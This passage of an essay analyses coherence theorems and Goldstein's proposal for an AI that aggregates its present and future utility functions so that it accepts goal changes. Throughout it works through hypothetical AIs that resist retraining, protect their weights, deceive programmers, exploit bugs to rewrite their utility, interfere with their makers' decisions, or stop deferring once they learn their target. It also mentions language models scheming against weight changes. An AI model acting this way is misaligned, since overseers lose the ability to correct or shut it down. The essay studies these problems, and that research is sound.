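But on Tuesday the AI has to settle for 16 staples when it could have 18, and Monday's production is already finished. If it considers only its current utility function, it has no reason to keep the plan. Pettigrew's idea that past selves can earn some weight by their sacrifices, and more weight by greater ones, would give it a reason. Monday's self gave up 2 clips and made 8 staples it didn't want. Tuesday's self would need to give clips a weight of only a little over 20% to choose the mixed mode. Pettigrew presents giving past selves this weight as an obligation,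 but an agent that ignores the obligation can still be coherent at every moment.

The case for planning as one agent also depends on how much the selves have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* focuses on agents whose choices serve their large, lasting concerns badly, such as someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement. It notes that inconsistency may be inevitable for an agent so fragmented over time that it has no lasting concerns. Aneri will probably still care about her friends and her health after her values change, so both of her selves can accept some reasons to plan. An AI may keep none of its concerns when engineers overwrite its utility function. Its designers could give it a disposition to keep old plans, but it would then go on making some clips after they had asked for staples.

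## What this means for arguments that coherent agents maximise a fixed utility function

Goldstein's agent can satisfy the axioms every day and still rank the same things differently from one day to the next. This matters for a well-known argument that capable AI systems will each pursue one goal and protect it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. In its full form, the argument has four steps:

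1. Capable agents avoid exploitation. They don't make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, by their own lights, than another series they could have made.
2. An agent that avoids exploitation satisfies the VNM axioms.
3. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximises the expectation of some utility function.
4. A capable agent therefore has one lasting goal about the world, and will resist attempts to change it.

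The third step is the VNM theorem. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) supports the first two steps with examples. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. He could spend $1 million on a liver for one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves 100. If he spends well, there is some price per life, such as $500,000, where he funds every option that costs less per life, unless it is too big for his budget, and refuses every option that costs more. If no price fits his choices, he could save more lives with the same money. The argument is only about the pattern of his choices, so Robert may never have thought of a price.

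Another example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it, so the reversal violates independence. Yudkowsky turns this reversal into a money pump. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move a switch from the $1 million to the gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back.

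Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs. He also says that coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value, so the essay doesn't derive a lasting goal. Other writers go further. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reports in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that authors typically add that coherent agents will seek power and resist attempts to modify their goals. Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* defines a VNM-agent as one that keeps a fixed utility function forever, unless something interferes with its circuitry.

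### From a utility function to a lasting goal

Aggregation is compatible with the first three steps, as long as we apply them at a single moment. The AI whose goals change at noon, for example, has one ranking in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the theorem applies to each separately.

The fourth step also depends on what the utility function rewards. A clip maximiser resists becoming a staple maximiser only because it cares about nothing but clips, and no axiom requires that. In Goldstein's example, an equally coherent AI gives up its goal willingly.

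Someone who wants to save the fourth step can apply the exploitation argument across time. Yudkowsky has an example that suits this purpose. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, and makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She has lost three apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that no single exchange rate fits her trades. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

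Suppose, though, that Alice stopped liking oranges after the first trade. Each trade was then an improvement by her tastes at the time, but she still ends up worse off by both her old and her new tastes. An agent that wanted to rule out every such loss over its whole life would have to trade as if its tastes never changed. This is a better argument for a lasting utility function than the VNM theorem provides, and it counts against Goldstein's agent, which gives its past utility functions no weight.

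Even so, it doesn't establish that the agent will keep the goal it started with. An agent that gave constant weights to all of its selves would also trade at one rate for life, and that rate would reflect goals it didn't start with. Alice could also have avoided this particular loss with foresight, as the AI with the clips and staples did.

The Allais trades are just as ambiguous, because an observer who sees only the payments can't tell which axiom failed, or whether any did. Suppose $1 million is worth 1 util to someone and $5 million is worth 2. Before the toss, they pay for the gamble, because 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 is more than 0.5 × 1. While the coin is in the air, their tastes change, and $5 million is now worth only 1.05. They pay to switch back, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 is less than 1. They satisfied independence throughout, yet made the same trades and lost the same two pennies as someone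 who violates it.

### Whether a more complicated function saves the argument

The strongest reply is that the aggregate is just a more complicated utility function. An aggregating agent would then be an ordinary utility maximiser, and the argument would apply to it in full. Goldstein accepted the first claim, that the aggregate is a utility function, when a commenter suggested it.

The reply is correct at any one moment, but it removes most of the reason to worry about the conclusion. If a function that assigns higher utility to changing goals counts as a utility function, then we can't tell whether an AI will defend its present goal just from knowing that it maximises one, and we would have to look at the function itself.

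The reply has a further problem over the AI's whole life. The AI prefers X, the 100 clips, in the morning and Y, the 60 staples, in the afternoon. No single function on X and Y can rank each above the other. One function can fit both halves of the day only if we divide the outcomes further, so that getting X by a morning trade and keeping X in the afternoon count as different outcomes.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, shows how easily we can redescribe preferences that seem circular so that they are not. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences are not circular if we say that it values a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3.

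For the AI that traded Y for X and back again, we can also give a utility of 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those trades, and 0 to every other history. The AI then maximises one function for its whole life, and losing the clip and staple is part of its goal. If it had refused both trades, we would have given the 1 to that history instead.

A defender of this reply can therefore use either a simple utility function that changes at noon or a lifelong one chosen to match whatever the AI did. Neither function is both simple enough for making predictions and permanent enough to support the claim that the goal never changes.

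### When any behaviour fits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general version of this point in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rank that history above all others.

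This is less of a trick than it may seem, since people often do care about the route. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions travellers who pay an airline and end up back at home. They haven't been money-pumped, because they wanted the trip. The essay also considers an agent that only twitches, which may have specific preferences about whole histories and want exactly the twitching it does.

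The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms contribute little to these arguments on their own. In a world without chance, an AI that can predict the result of everything it does never faces a real lottery, so continuity and independence don't constrain its choices. The other two axioms, completeness and transitivity, require only that it rank all outcomes without cycles. The top outcome could be that it makes as many paperclips as possible, or that its makers switch it off this afternoon. If the AI is dangerous in that world, the danger comes from what it ranks highest.

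The objection does not show that capable AI systems will lack goals. The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts likewise argues that there is a force towards goal-directedness, which is a weaker claim than that every coherent agent is goal-directed.

The most convincing way to fill the gap is to appeal to how AI systems are trained. Engineers usually score a system on results, such as whether it wins the game or whether the program runs. A system that preferred to go in circles for its own sake would score badly, so training would tend to remove that preference. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results, but it depends on how people train AI, and someone could train a system differently. The argument also leaves aggregation open, because training can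 make a system good at producing clips without determining how it evaluates a future in which it wants staples.

Bales similarly concludes that the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility is informative only if we can say something about its utility function and its probabilities. If we can choose either freely, we can fit any behaviour. He suggests that AI systems might have relatively simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute. The functions might also be broad. For example, an AI that gets 1 util for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would have a reason to survive and gather resources.

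Requiring the utility function to be simple would exclude one that rewards a single exact sequence of trades, but not Goldstein's aggregate, which can be written in one line as the average of the values that the present and future functions assign. Requiring it to be broad wouldn't exclude the aggregate either, since both components can count paperclips and staples anywhere, for as long as the AI runs. An aggregating AI could therefore seek resources as strongly as a plain maximiser and still be willing to change what it uses them for.

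### Scoring only final states

Restricting utility to the final state of the world also gives coherence some content, because an agent can then no longer defend a strange series of choices by saying that it enjoyed making them.

Defining utility only on final states can make an AI that behaves well count as incoherent. Suppose an AI can either let its makers decide openly whether to give it the staple function or trick them into doing so. The open route leads to the change 90% of the time, and the trick 95% of the time. The final state depends only on whether the change happens, not on the route taken. If the AI prefers the changed state, it must prefer the trick, which makes that state more likely. If it prefers the unchanged state, it will choose the open route over the trick, but would rather have no change at all. No utility function on these final states lets the AI both welcome the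 change and prefer the open route.

If outcomes are whole histories, the difficulty disappears. The designers can assign a lower utility to any history that contains a trick, and an AI that chooses the open route will satisfy all four axioms. The apparent conflict between coherence and letting people correct an AI therefore depends on scoring only final states. People care about how an AI gets its results as well as what the results are, so it would be odd if their standard for a well-behaved AI ignored the route.

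Wentworth and Lorell defend the restriction in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They consider a world with a fixed number of time steps, in which the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. Only the final state has any value. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state at each time. They prove that some policies are optimal only when every final state has the same value.

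Their example is a policy of staying put in a world where the agent can move from any state to any other. If the agent stays in A when it could go to B, then A must be at least as good as B. But the agent also stays in B when it could go to A, so B must be at least as good as A. This holds for every pair, so all the states must be equally good.

The proof extends the same idea by working backwards from the end. Each earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose that at some time the agent moves to P instead of Q from one state, and to Q instead of P from another. For both moves to be optimal, P and Q must have the same value, and so must the final states the agent reaches from them. If conflicts like this link all the final states, those states must all have the same value. If the conflicts don't link them all, the policy is optimal for some set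 of values that aren't all equal. A similar result holds for an agent that is only nearly optimal, with nearly equal values in place of equal ones.

Wentworth and Lorell stress that the result depends on giving no reward along the way. If we could add rewards at every step, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. They compare this to electric fields, where someone who can put charges anywhere can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in the empty space away from charges. Similarly, coherence restricts an agent's behaviour when its goal is far in the future.

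A commenter objected that coherence theorems are supposed to derive utilities from preferences, whereas this one starts with values assigned to outcomes. The commenter also asked why a superintelligent AI should be the kind of agent the restriction describes. The answer was that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must be close to maximising a utility function over distant outcomes. This is plausible, but the commenter replied that having preferences about a distant outcome, and plans for it, still falls some way short of maximising it.

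The theorem is also quite weak as a test for exploitation. The AI that swapped Y for X and back ended the day with Y, but with one fewer clip and one fewer staple. Its policy is optimal if we give that final state a value of 2, Y with nothing missing a value of 1, and X a value of 0. These are strange values for an AI that likes clips in the morning and staples in the afternoon, but the theorem allows them. The trades count as a mistake only if we also assume that more clips and staples are better.

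Whether an AI with changing goals passes the test depends on what the final state includes. Suppose the AI can take 100 clips or 60 staples at the last step. It takes the clips if its file contains the clip function and the staples if its file contains the staple function. If final states record only the goods, the AI has made opposite choices between the same two options, so they must be equally good and the policy fails. If final states also record the file, there are four of them, so the AI never makes opposite choices between the same two and the policy passes. The same is true of a plain maximiser whose makers can overwrite its goals.

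If an AI's goals change twice, calculating aggregated utility requires even more detail about its history. Two histories could both end with 500 clips, 500 staples and a utility function that assigns 10 utils to each staple. In one, the AI's three selves want clips, clips and staples. In the other, they want clips, tacks and staples. With equal weights, the first history scores (500 + 500 + 5000)/3 = 2000. The second scores (500 + 0 + 5000)/3, or about 1833, because the AI has made no tacks. The final states are identical unless something in them records the AI's earlier goals.

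Goldstein's aggregate is therefore a utility function over histories, even though each of its components may depend only on final states. Once we know the component functions, the weights and the common scale, we can use it to make definite predictions about which changes of goal the AI will accept, so it isn't empty in the way that a function rewarding one exact sequence of trades is.

### Whether avoiding exploitation requires the axioms

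The dispute so far has granted that exploitation pushes agents towards the axioms. EJT denies that any theorem establishes this. He defines a coherence theorem as one that shows that an agent will be liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He then goes through the theorems that people cite:

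- The VNM theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem connect sets of axioms with utility functions. None of them mentions dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and leave its preferences alone. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.
- The complete class theorem does show that undominated policies maximise expected utility. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

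He also finds gaps in Omohundro's original derivation, which overlooks completeness and continuity.

That leaves the money-pump arguments. EJT focuses on the one for completeness because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, assumes completeness when arguing for the other axioms.

An agent violates completeness if it has a gap between two options, meaning that it has no preference between them but isn't indifferent, because it doesn't regard them as equally good. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if the egg comes with a dollar.

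In the pump, an agent that has A is offered B, which it can't rank against A, and accepts. It is then offered A−, a slightly worse version of A, which it can't rank against B either. If it accepts again, it has swapped A for something strictly worse.

EJT replies that the agent need not accept both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses A−. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the policy never requires it to act against a preference. That would happen only if the policy ruled out an option worse than A when the only other option was worse still. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

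An agent with preference gaps has to consider more than the present trade. Wentworth had suggested that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This rule avoids the money pump, but it can make the agent miss an improvement. If the agent has A, with a gap between A and B, and is offered first B for A and then a better version of A for B, it refuses the first trade and so cannot make the second.

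One of the two main replies to EJT's essay objected to its title, saying that the cited results are real theorems about coherence in a looser sense. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* supports this usage, because it includes results that map coherent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure as well as results about dominated strategies. EJT seems right to answer that calling the results coherence theorems doesn't save the argument, which depends on the link to dominated strategies.

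The same commenter challenged EJT to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. This is a fairer challenge, because even if such an agent can avoid exploitation, people may not build it.

One candidate is an agent with several selves and no common scale. Suppose it has two selves and ranks options only when both agree. The clip self prefers 1000 clips to 500 clips plus 500 staples, and the staple self prefers the reverse, so the agent has no preference. Adding one clip to either option doesn't change this, so the agent has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent. Goldstein's average closes the gap only because the designers have decided how many clips a staple is worth. An aggregating agent's preferences are complete because of that decision, not because of any pressure to avoid exploitation.

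EJT's policy works less well for an agent whose goals change. The AI that traded Y for X in the morning would have to refuse Y minus a staple in the afternoon, because it has already given up a clip and would end up with less than the Y it turned down. But by then it values what it has at 0 and the offer at 59. An agent with preference gaps can follow the policy without giving up anything it prefers, because its preferences are the same at each choice. An agent whose goals change would have to pass up something it now prefers out of commitment to its earlier self.

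### Whether capable AI systems will avoid exploitation

Bales questions the other early step, the claim that capable AI will avoid exploitation. The usual argument for this claim is that people will work hard to make AI systems competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent.

He points out that successful institutions can be exploitable. Suppose a company has three directors who rank three plans:

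| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | X | Y | Z |
| Two | Y | Z | X |
| Three | Z | X | Y |

A board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which can make it exploitable. Many boards still decide by vote, despite fierce competition between companies. Democracies can be exploitable in a similar way because each election can bring in a government with different preferences, much as an AI's makers can change its goals. Each government might be coherent for its whole term, and a country may accept some waste between terms because it values being able to replace its government.

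Immunity also gives an agent only limited protection. An exploiter has to know about the weakness, want to use it and control the goods in question. Even then, there are easier ways to take advantage of someone. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more than others. An AI that satisfied every axiom could still be exploited in both ways.

Immunity also has drawbacks. An agent could spend the effort of making its preferences coherent on something else, such as understanding finance better. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, exact expected utility maximisation can be impossible to compute, although good approximations may be feasible. An AI with circular preferences may also be reluctant to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the successor has to drop one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C will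 pay to swap C for A, and the original AI will see this as paying for the worse option.

Constant weights would protect an AI with changeable goals, but their main drawback is that they also make those goals harder to change. Its designers might reasonably prefer an AI that occasionally loses a clip and a staple to one that holds on to its first goal.

Bales also finds a gap in the case for continuity. Suppose an agent won't accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It will then pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or an even smaller one. This looks foolish, but it isn't a money pump because the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might behave this way. Bales reads the literature more strictly than EJT, who credits Gustafsson with a money-pump argument for every axiom. However,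 Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds as a way of modelling how advanced AI will behave.

Bales expects that exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. This weaker claim is more believable than the original, but it gives little support to the idea that an AI will have a lasting goal, since its makers may change its goals rarely and keep the timing secret.

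More intelligence doesn't obviously bring more coherence, either. Bales cites findings that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms more preferences about them, which gives it more chances to contradict itself. He doesn't regard this as decisive.

### Other kinds of stable mind

Salamon suspects that becoming a VNM-agent is one of several simple, self-reinforcing patterns that a mind might settle into as it gets smarter. People may get better at whichever pattern they believe they should follow, whether that is maximising expected utility or something else. The VNM theorem would then describe one of these patterns, under assumptions that real minds meet only approximately.

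Her main example is an economy. It has no fixed utility function, because people with different aims gain and lose money, yet it gets better at producing things over time. It also violates independence, because the risk of a flood can change what it produces even when no flood comes. Suppose a baker with £100 and a brewer with £80 both want the last of the barley. If there is no risk of a flood, the baker outbids the brewer and the barley becomes bread. If a flood is possible, the baker spends £40 on flood walls. Even if the flood doesn't come, the baker has only £60 left, so the brewer wins and the barley becomes beer.

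Salamon admits she doesn't know how an economy could protect itself from invaders, thieves or people who hack its central bank. But she says she doesn't know how a VNM-agent would hold together either, or prevent new goals from taking over parts of its processor. Her comparison doesn't settle whether a fixed utility function is more stable than the alternatives.

In the comments, Byrnes agrees that many preferences, including preferences about following norms or being helpful, would survive an agent's reflection on them, because the agent would use its present preferences to judge any plan to drop them. This reasoning fits a plain maximiser better than an aggregating one.

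Byrnes thinks competition is a bigger concern. Other things being equal, an AI that cares only about the distant future will have more influence on it than one that also cares about keeping humans in control. Salamon replies that such an agent might do better by creating minds with other goals. If it wants to map one branch of mathematics, for example, it might create researchers who love mathematics in general, since it couldn't supervise them all the time. Caring only about the distant future also doesn't require an unchanging goal, since the clip and staple functions could both be about the year 3000.

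Language models sometimes act like the agents in the four-step argument, for instance by scheming to prevent changes to their weights. Salamon offers several explanations. Models may be converging on what any smart mind becomes. They may be imitating what people have written about AI. Or they may be developing into something else that looks like a VNM agent only in some situations, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat.

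Asking a model to choose between many pairs of lotteries could help establish whether one utility function fits its choices at the time. It wouldn't separate a plain maximiser from an aggregating one, because both would pass the test. To tell them apart, a tester would have to question a system that expects its goals to change, before they do. In the morning, the aggregating AI will give up its clips for enough staples, but a plain clip maximiser won't do so for any number of staples. By the afternoon, both will want only staples and give the same answers.

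## Whether an aggregating agent lets its goals be changed

An aggregating AI can accept a new utility function and still resist a new way of combining functions. Its makers might want to change a component utility, such as the one that counts paperclips, or the aggregation rule, meaning the weights and the practice of averaging itself. Goldstein's draft is about changes to components. The AI in his example accepts the staple function because the staple self's score goes into the average. A new rule adds no score, so the AI can evaluate it only by its results, using the rule it already has.

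### Why agents protect what they maximise

The argument that a paperclip maximiser will resist being given a new utility function applies to almost any goal. Soares and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* that it holds even if the agent knows its programmers had meant to give it a different function. They add that the agent may then have a reason to deceive its programmers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces the problem to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent already has values when it learns new ones, and its existing values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process.

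The argument assumes that the agent scores the future by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens without that assumption. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

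| Type of agent | Function that scores the future | Foresees how the change would affect its play? | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Makes no difference | Uses it |
| Ignorant | Present | No | Has no preference, and may use it by accident |
| Realistic | Present | Yes | Leaves it alone, because its later self would stop trying to win |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only those changes to itself that are harmless by the standard of its first utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. This stability is desirable if the first function is right, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will resist if the function is wrong and the designers try to correct it.

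Goldstein's agent foresees its later behaviour, as the realistic agent does, but scores the results partly by its future utility function, as the hedonistic agent does. Suppose a chess program gives equal weight to its present and future functions, and would win no games after using the bug. Its future function scores that outcome at 1 and its present function scores it at 0, so the average is 0.5. The program therefore leaves the bug alone if it expects to win 60% of its games without it, but uses the bug if it expects to win only 40%. The weight on the future function makes the program open to correction, but also gives it a reason to use the bug when it expects to win fewer than half its games.

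### Changing the rule

The rule only matters if the AI will make more than one decision, so we need a third period. Suppose the AI has the paperclip function for the first two periods and will have made 1000 paperclips by the end of the second. Its makers will then offer it a staple function that assigns 4.5 utils to each staple. In the third period it can make 500 of either item.

| | Refuse the staple function | Accept it |
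|---|---|---|
| AI in the second period (two selves, equal weights) | 1500 | (1000 + 2250)/2 = 1625 |
| AI in the first period (three selves, equal weights) | 1500 | (1000 + 1000 + 2250)/3 ≈ 1417 |

The later AI will accept the change to its goals, and the earlier AI would rather it refused. They disagree because the later AI gives no weight to the self that came before it. If the earlier AI could bind its later self by rewriting the rule so that past selves kept their weight, it would give up as many as 83 utils to do so. Goldstein leaves past selves out so that people can go on correcting the AI, but the AI has a reason to put them back.

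At 10 utils per staple, the earlier and later AI agree, since the earlier AI now scores acceptance at about 2333. But this gives the earlier AI a reason to resist if its makers want to change the weights. Suppose they decide that sweet offers are risky and want the present self to count for 90%. The later AI would then score the staple function at 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 5000 = 1400 and refuse it. The earlier AI would lose 833 utils, so it protects its weights for the same reason a paperclip maximiser protects its paperclip function.

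The makers can get around this by offering the new weights and a sweet function together. If they install the staple function immediately, at 10 utils, the first-period AI scores the result at (500 + 10,000 + 10,000)/3 ≈ 6833 and accepts the package, because it judges the new weights only by what they lead to.

This helps to settle whether the AI is a non-corrigible agent with a complicated utility function, which Goldstein called a partly verbal question. Its makers can correct its component functions if they pay enough, but the AI resists changes to the aggregate, as an agent would with any function it maximises. The commenter who raised the question also asked whether modelling the AI this way would require redrawing the agent's boundary, perhaps to include the humans. It wouldn't, as long as the outcomes record which function the humans install.

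A designer could try to make the AI care about the rule directly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) proposes an agent with five separate utilities, covering deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. One term penalises the agent for making its own utilities and weights differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. This counts against an agent that rewrites its weights or persuades people to do so, and it should also count against one that blocks a change people were about to make.

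Byrnes proposes a looser approach in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. His AI scores each plan both on how many paperclips it will produce and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. A plan to resist correction scores badly on the second, whether the correction is to the paperclip function or to the weights, but a large enough gain in paperclips could still outweigh that low score. One commenter objected, fairly it seems, that the proposal is too abstract to assess until someone defines "humans remain in control" mathematically for a toy environment.

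### Correcting the AI again and again

Sweetening must offer more utility each time it is used. Suppose the AI has made 500 of its current item, worth v utils each, and can make either 500 more or 500 of a new item worth x utils each. As usual, both selves have equal weight, past selves have none, and the new utility function assigns no value to the old item.

Keep: 1000v

Switch: (500v + 500x)/2

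Switching is better only if x is more than 3v. If a paperclip is worth 1 util, a staple must be worth more than 3. After switching, the AI faces the same choice as a staple maximiser, so a tack must be worth more than 9 utils, and the next item more than 27. For the tenth correction, each new item must be worth more than 59,049 utils.

If the AI's utility function can't assign more than 1000 utils to an item, its makers can correct it six times. Goldstein advises starting with a dull function, but making the starting value a thousand times smaller allows only six more corrections.

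The factor of three depends on the set-up. It is 2 if the AI has made nothing before the offer, and 12 if it has already made 5000 paperclips, because the new self does not value them. The factor rises from 3 to 11 if the present self gets 90% of the weight. It is still 2 if the present self gets no weight, because an AI that keeps its utility function will have a later self that values the old paperclips as well as the new ones.

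The makers can't easily change the goal back, either. Suppose they install staples at 10 utils, wait until the AI has made 500, and then realise that paperclips were right. Staying with staples is worth 10,000 utils, while returning to paperclips at the original 1 util is worth (5000 + 1000)/2 = 3000, so the AI refuses. It will return only if each paperclip is worth more than 15 utils.

An agent that averages the utilities of its present and future selves will also refuse to have those utilities scaled down. Suppose the staple maximiser is asked to accept 1 util per staple instead of 10, and will make the same 1000 staples either way. If it accepts, its present self values the staples at 10,000 utils and its future self at 1000, for an average of 5500. If it refuses, both selves value them at 10,000, so it refuses.

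The makers can keep the sweetener from tripling with each correction by leaving every item at 1 util and adding a constant to everything the new function scores. If the present function has a constant of c and the new one has a constant of d, keeping is worth 1000 + c and switching is worth (1000 + c + d)/2, so d must exceed c by more than 1000. The successive constants are a little over 1000, 2000 and 3000. The tenth correction needs a constant of just over 10,000, instead of an item worth more than 59,049.

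Weighting selves by similarity makes the AI harder to correct. Suppose the new self starts with a weight of one half, and its weight halves each time its unit value quadruples relative to the old one. The factor rises from 3 to about 5.8, so successive corrections need values above 5.8, 34 and 198. If the weight instead halves each time the value doubles, the lost weight cancels out the added value, so switching never scores more than 750v and the AI refuses every correction.

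If the makers tune the weights to make the AI indifferent to the switch, they can choose smaller increases, but each new item must still be worth at least twice as much as the old one. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the new self needs all the weight. An indifferent AI will refuse the switch if accepting means losing a single paperclip.

Goldstein counts generality as an advantage of aggregation over utility indifference, which needs new tuning for each new goal. But in his proposal, the agent's makers also have to choose new numbers for each correction and keep raising them. A commenter on the draft added that later work on indifference methods does handle repeated changes of reward, though the original paper doesn't.

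### Trust

Besides sweetening, Goldstein's approach requires the AI to trust its makers to install the function they promise. He suggests that the makers could point to a record of keeping such promises, explain how they will make the change, and show that it serves their own interests.

Promising the AI more utility can make up for its lack of trust in its makers. Suppose the makers promise 10 utils per staple but might install 1 instead. The AI gets 2750 utils if they keep the promise and 500 if they break it, so it accepts if it thinks they are more than 22% likely to keep it. If they promise only 4 utils per staple, the AI gets 1250 if they keep the promise, so it accepts only if it thinks they are more than 67% likely to keep it.

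The makers have a good reason to break the promise. An AI with 1 util per staple wants the same things as one with 10, but it needs only a tenth as much utility to accept the next correction. A capable AI could work this out. Goldstein's suggestion that the makers show that they have an interest in the switch doesn't help, because they may want the AI to make staples without wanting it to value them at 10. They would need some way to commit to 10 utils per staple.

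The AI also doesn't need to be confident that staples are a good goal. If its makers offer it 10 utils per staple and a thief offers it 20 per tack, it will prefer the thief's offer, provided it can make as many tacks as staples and the two promises are equally reliable.

### Fully updated deference

Goldstein contrasts his proposal with another approach to corrigibility, which he associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and which does rely on people knowing better. In Russell's approach, the designers leave the AI uncertain about its own utility function so that it has a reason to listen to them. A commenter on Goldstein's draft recommended discussing the main objection to this approach, the problem of fully updated deference.

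*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. People who know the colour can tell the AI that it should let them stop it when it gets the colour wrong. But according to the LessWrong page on *updated deference*, the AI does even better by learning its target from observing people, after which it has no reason to defer to them.

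Suppose making paperclips in the right colour is worth 100 to an AI, the wrong colour is worth 0, and two colours are equally likely to be right. Guessing is worth 50. Leaving people in charge is worth 80, because they know the colour but have a one in five chance of cancelling the project. Watching them first and then acting alone is worth 95, because watching lowers the value by 5. So the AI watches. Once it knows the colour, acting alone is worth 100 and leaving people in charge is still worth 80, and it has learned nothing that gives it a reason to let them cancel the project.

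Uncertainty also doesn't protect against a mistake in the goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

An aggregating agent is coherent in a stronger sense than Goldstein's. Its utility function is an average of the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities, and the probabilities change only when it learns something. It can therefore keep the same standard for life and stick to its plans. This fixed standard is also why it eventually stops deferring to people. It treats everything they do as evidence about a target that they can't replace.

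Goldstein replies that aggregation doesn't immediately face this problem. His AI accepts correction for reasons other than uncertainty, so it has no special incentive to extract information from people. He is right that learning more won't eliminate its willingness to change. The commenter didn't think the problem always arises, but still thought it kept both aggregation and uncertainty from being complete solutions.

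An AI that can forecast its makers' decisions can again have a reason to interfere with them. Suppose they plan to install the staple function tomorrow, at 10 utils, and tonight they realise that staples would be a disaster. The AI values the planned change at 2750 and the cancellation at 1000, so it has a reason to stop them from changing their minds. Telling it about the disaster would make no difference, because neither of its functions counts disasters.

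### What other proposals give up

Utility indifference, a proposal that Soares and colleagues examine, gives the AI a normal utility function until someone presses its shutdown button, and a shutdown function afterward. The shutdown function includes compensation that makes the AI's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that this arrangement is a utility function over histories, not final states.

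The drawback is that the value of a history depends on probabilities. Suppose that, without a shutdown, heads on a coin toss is worth 10 and tails is worth 0, and that the makers might press the shutdown button after either result. Shutdown is then worth 5 if the coin is fair and 9 if it lands heads 90% of the time. Unless the outcomes record the odds, this violates independence. The AI is indifferent between certain heads and an even chance of heads or a shutdown after tails, because both are worth 10. If each is mixed evenly with certain tails and no shutdown, the first is worth 5 and the second 3.3, so the AI now prefers the first.

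In *Corrigibility*, each history includes the action that settled the odds, so for fixed beliefs each history has a single value and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold. The AI still behaves strangely, building a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. It does this because heads is then the only result without a shutdown, and the compensation for being shut down rises to match the value of heads.

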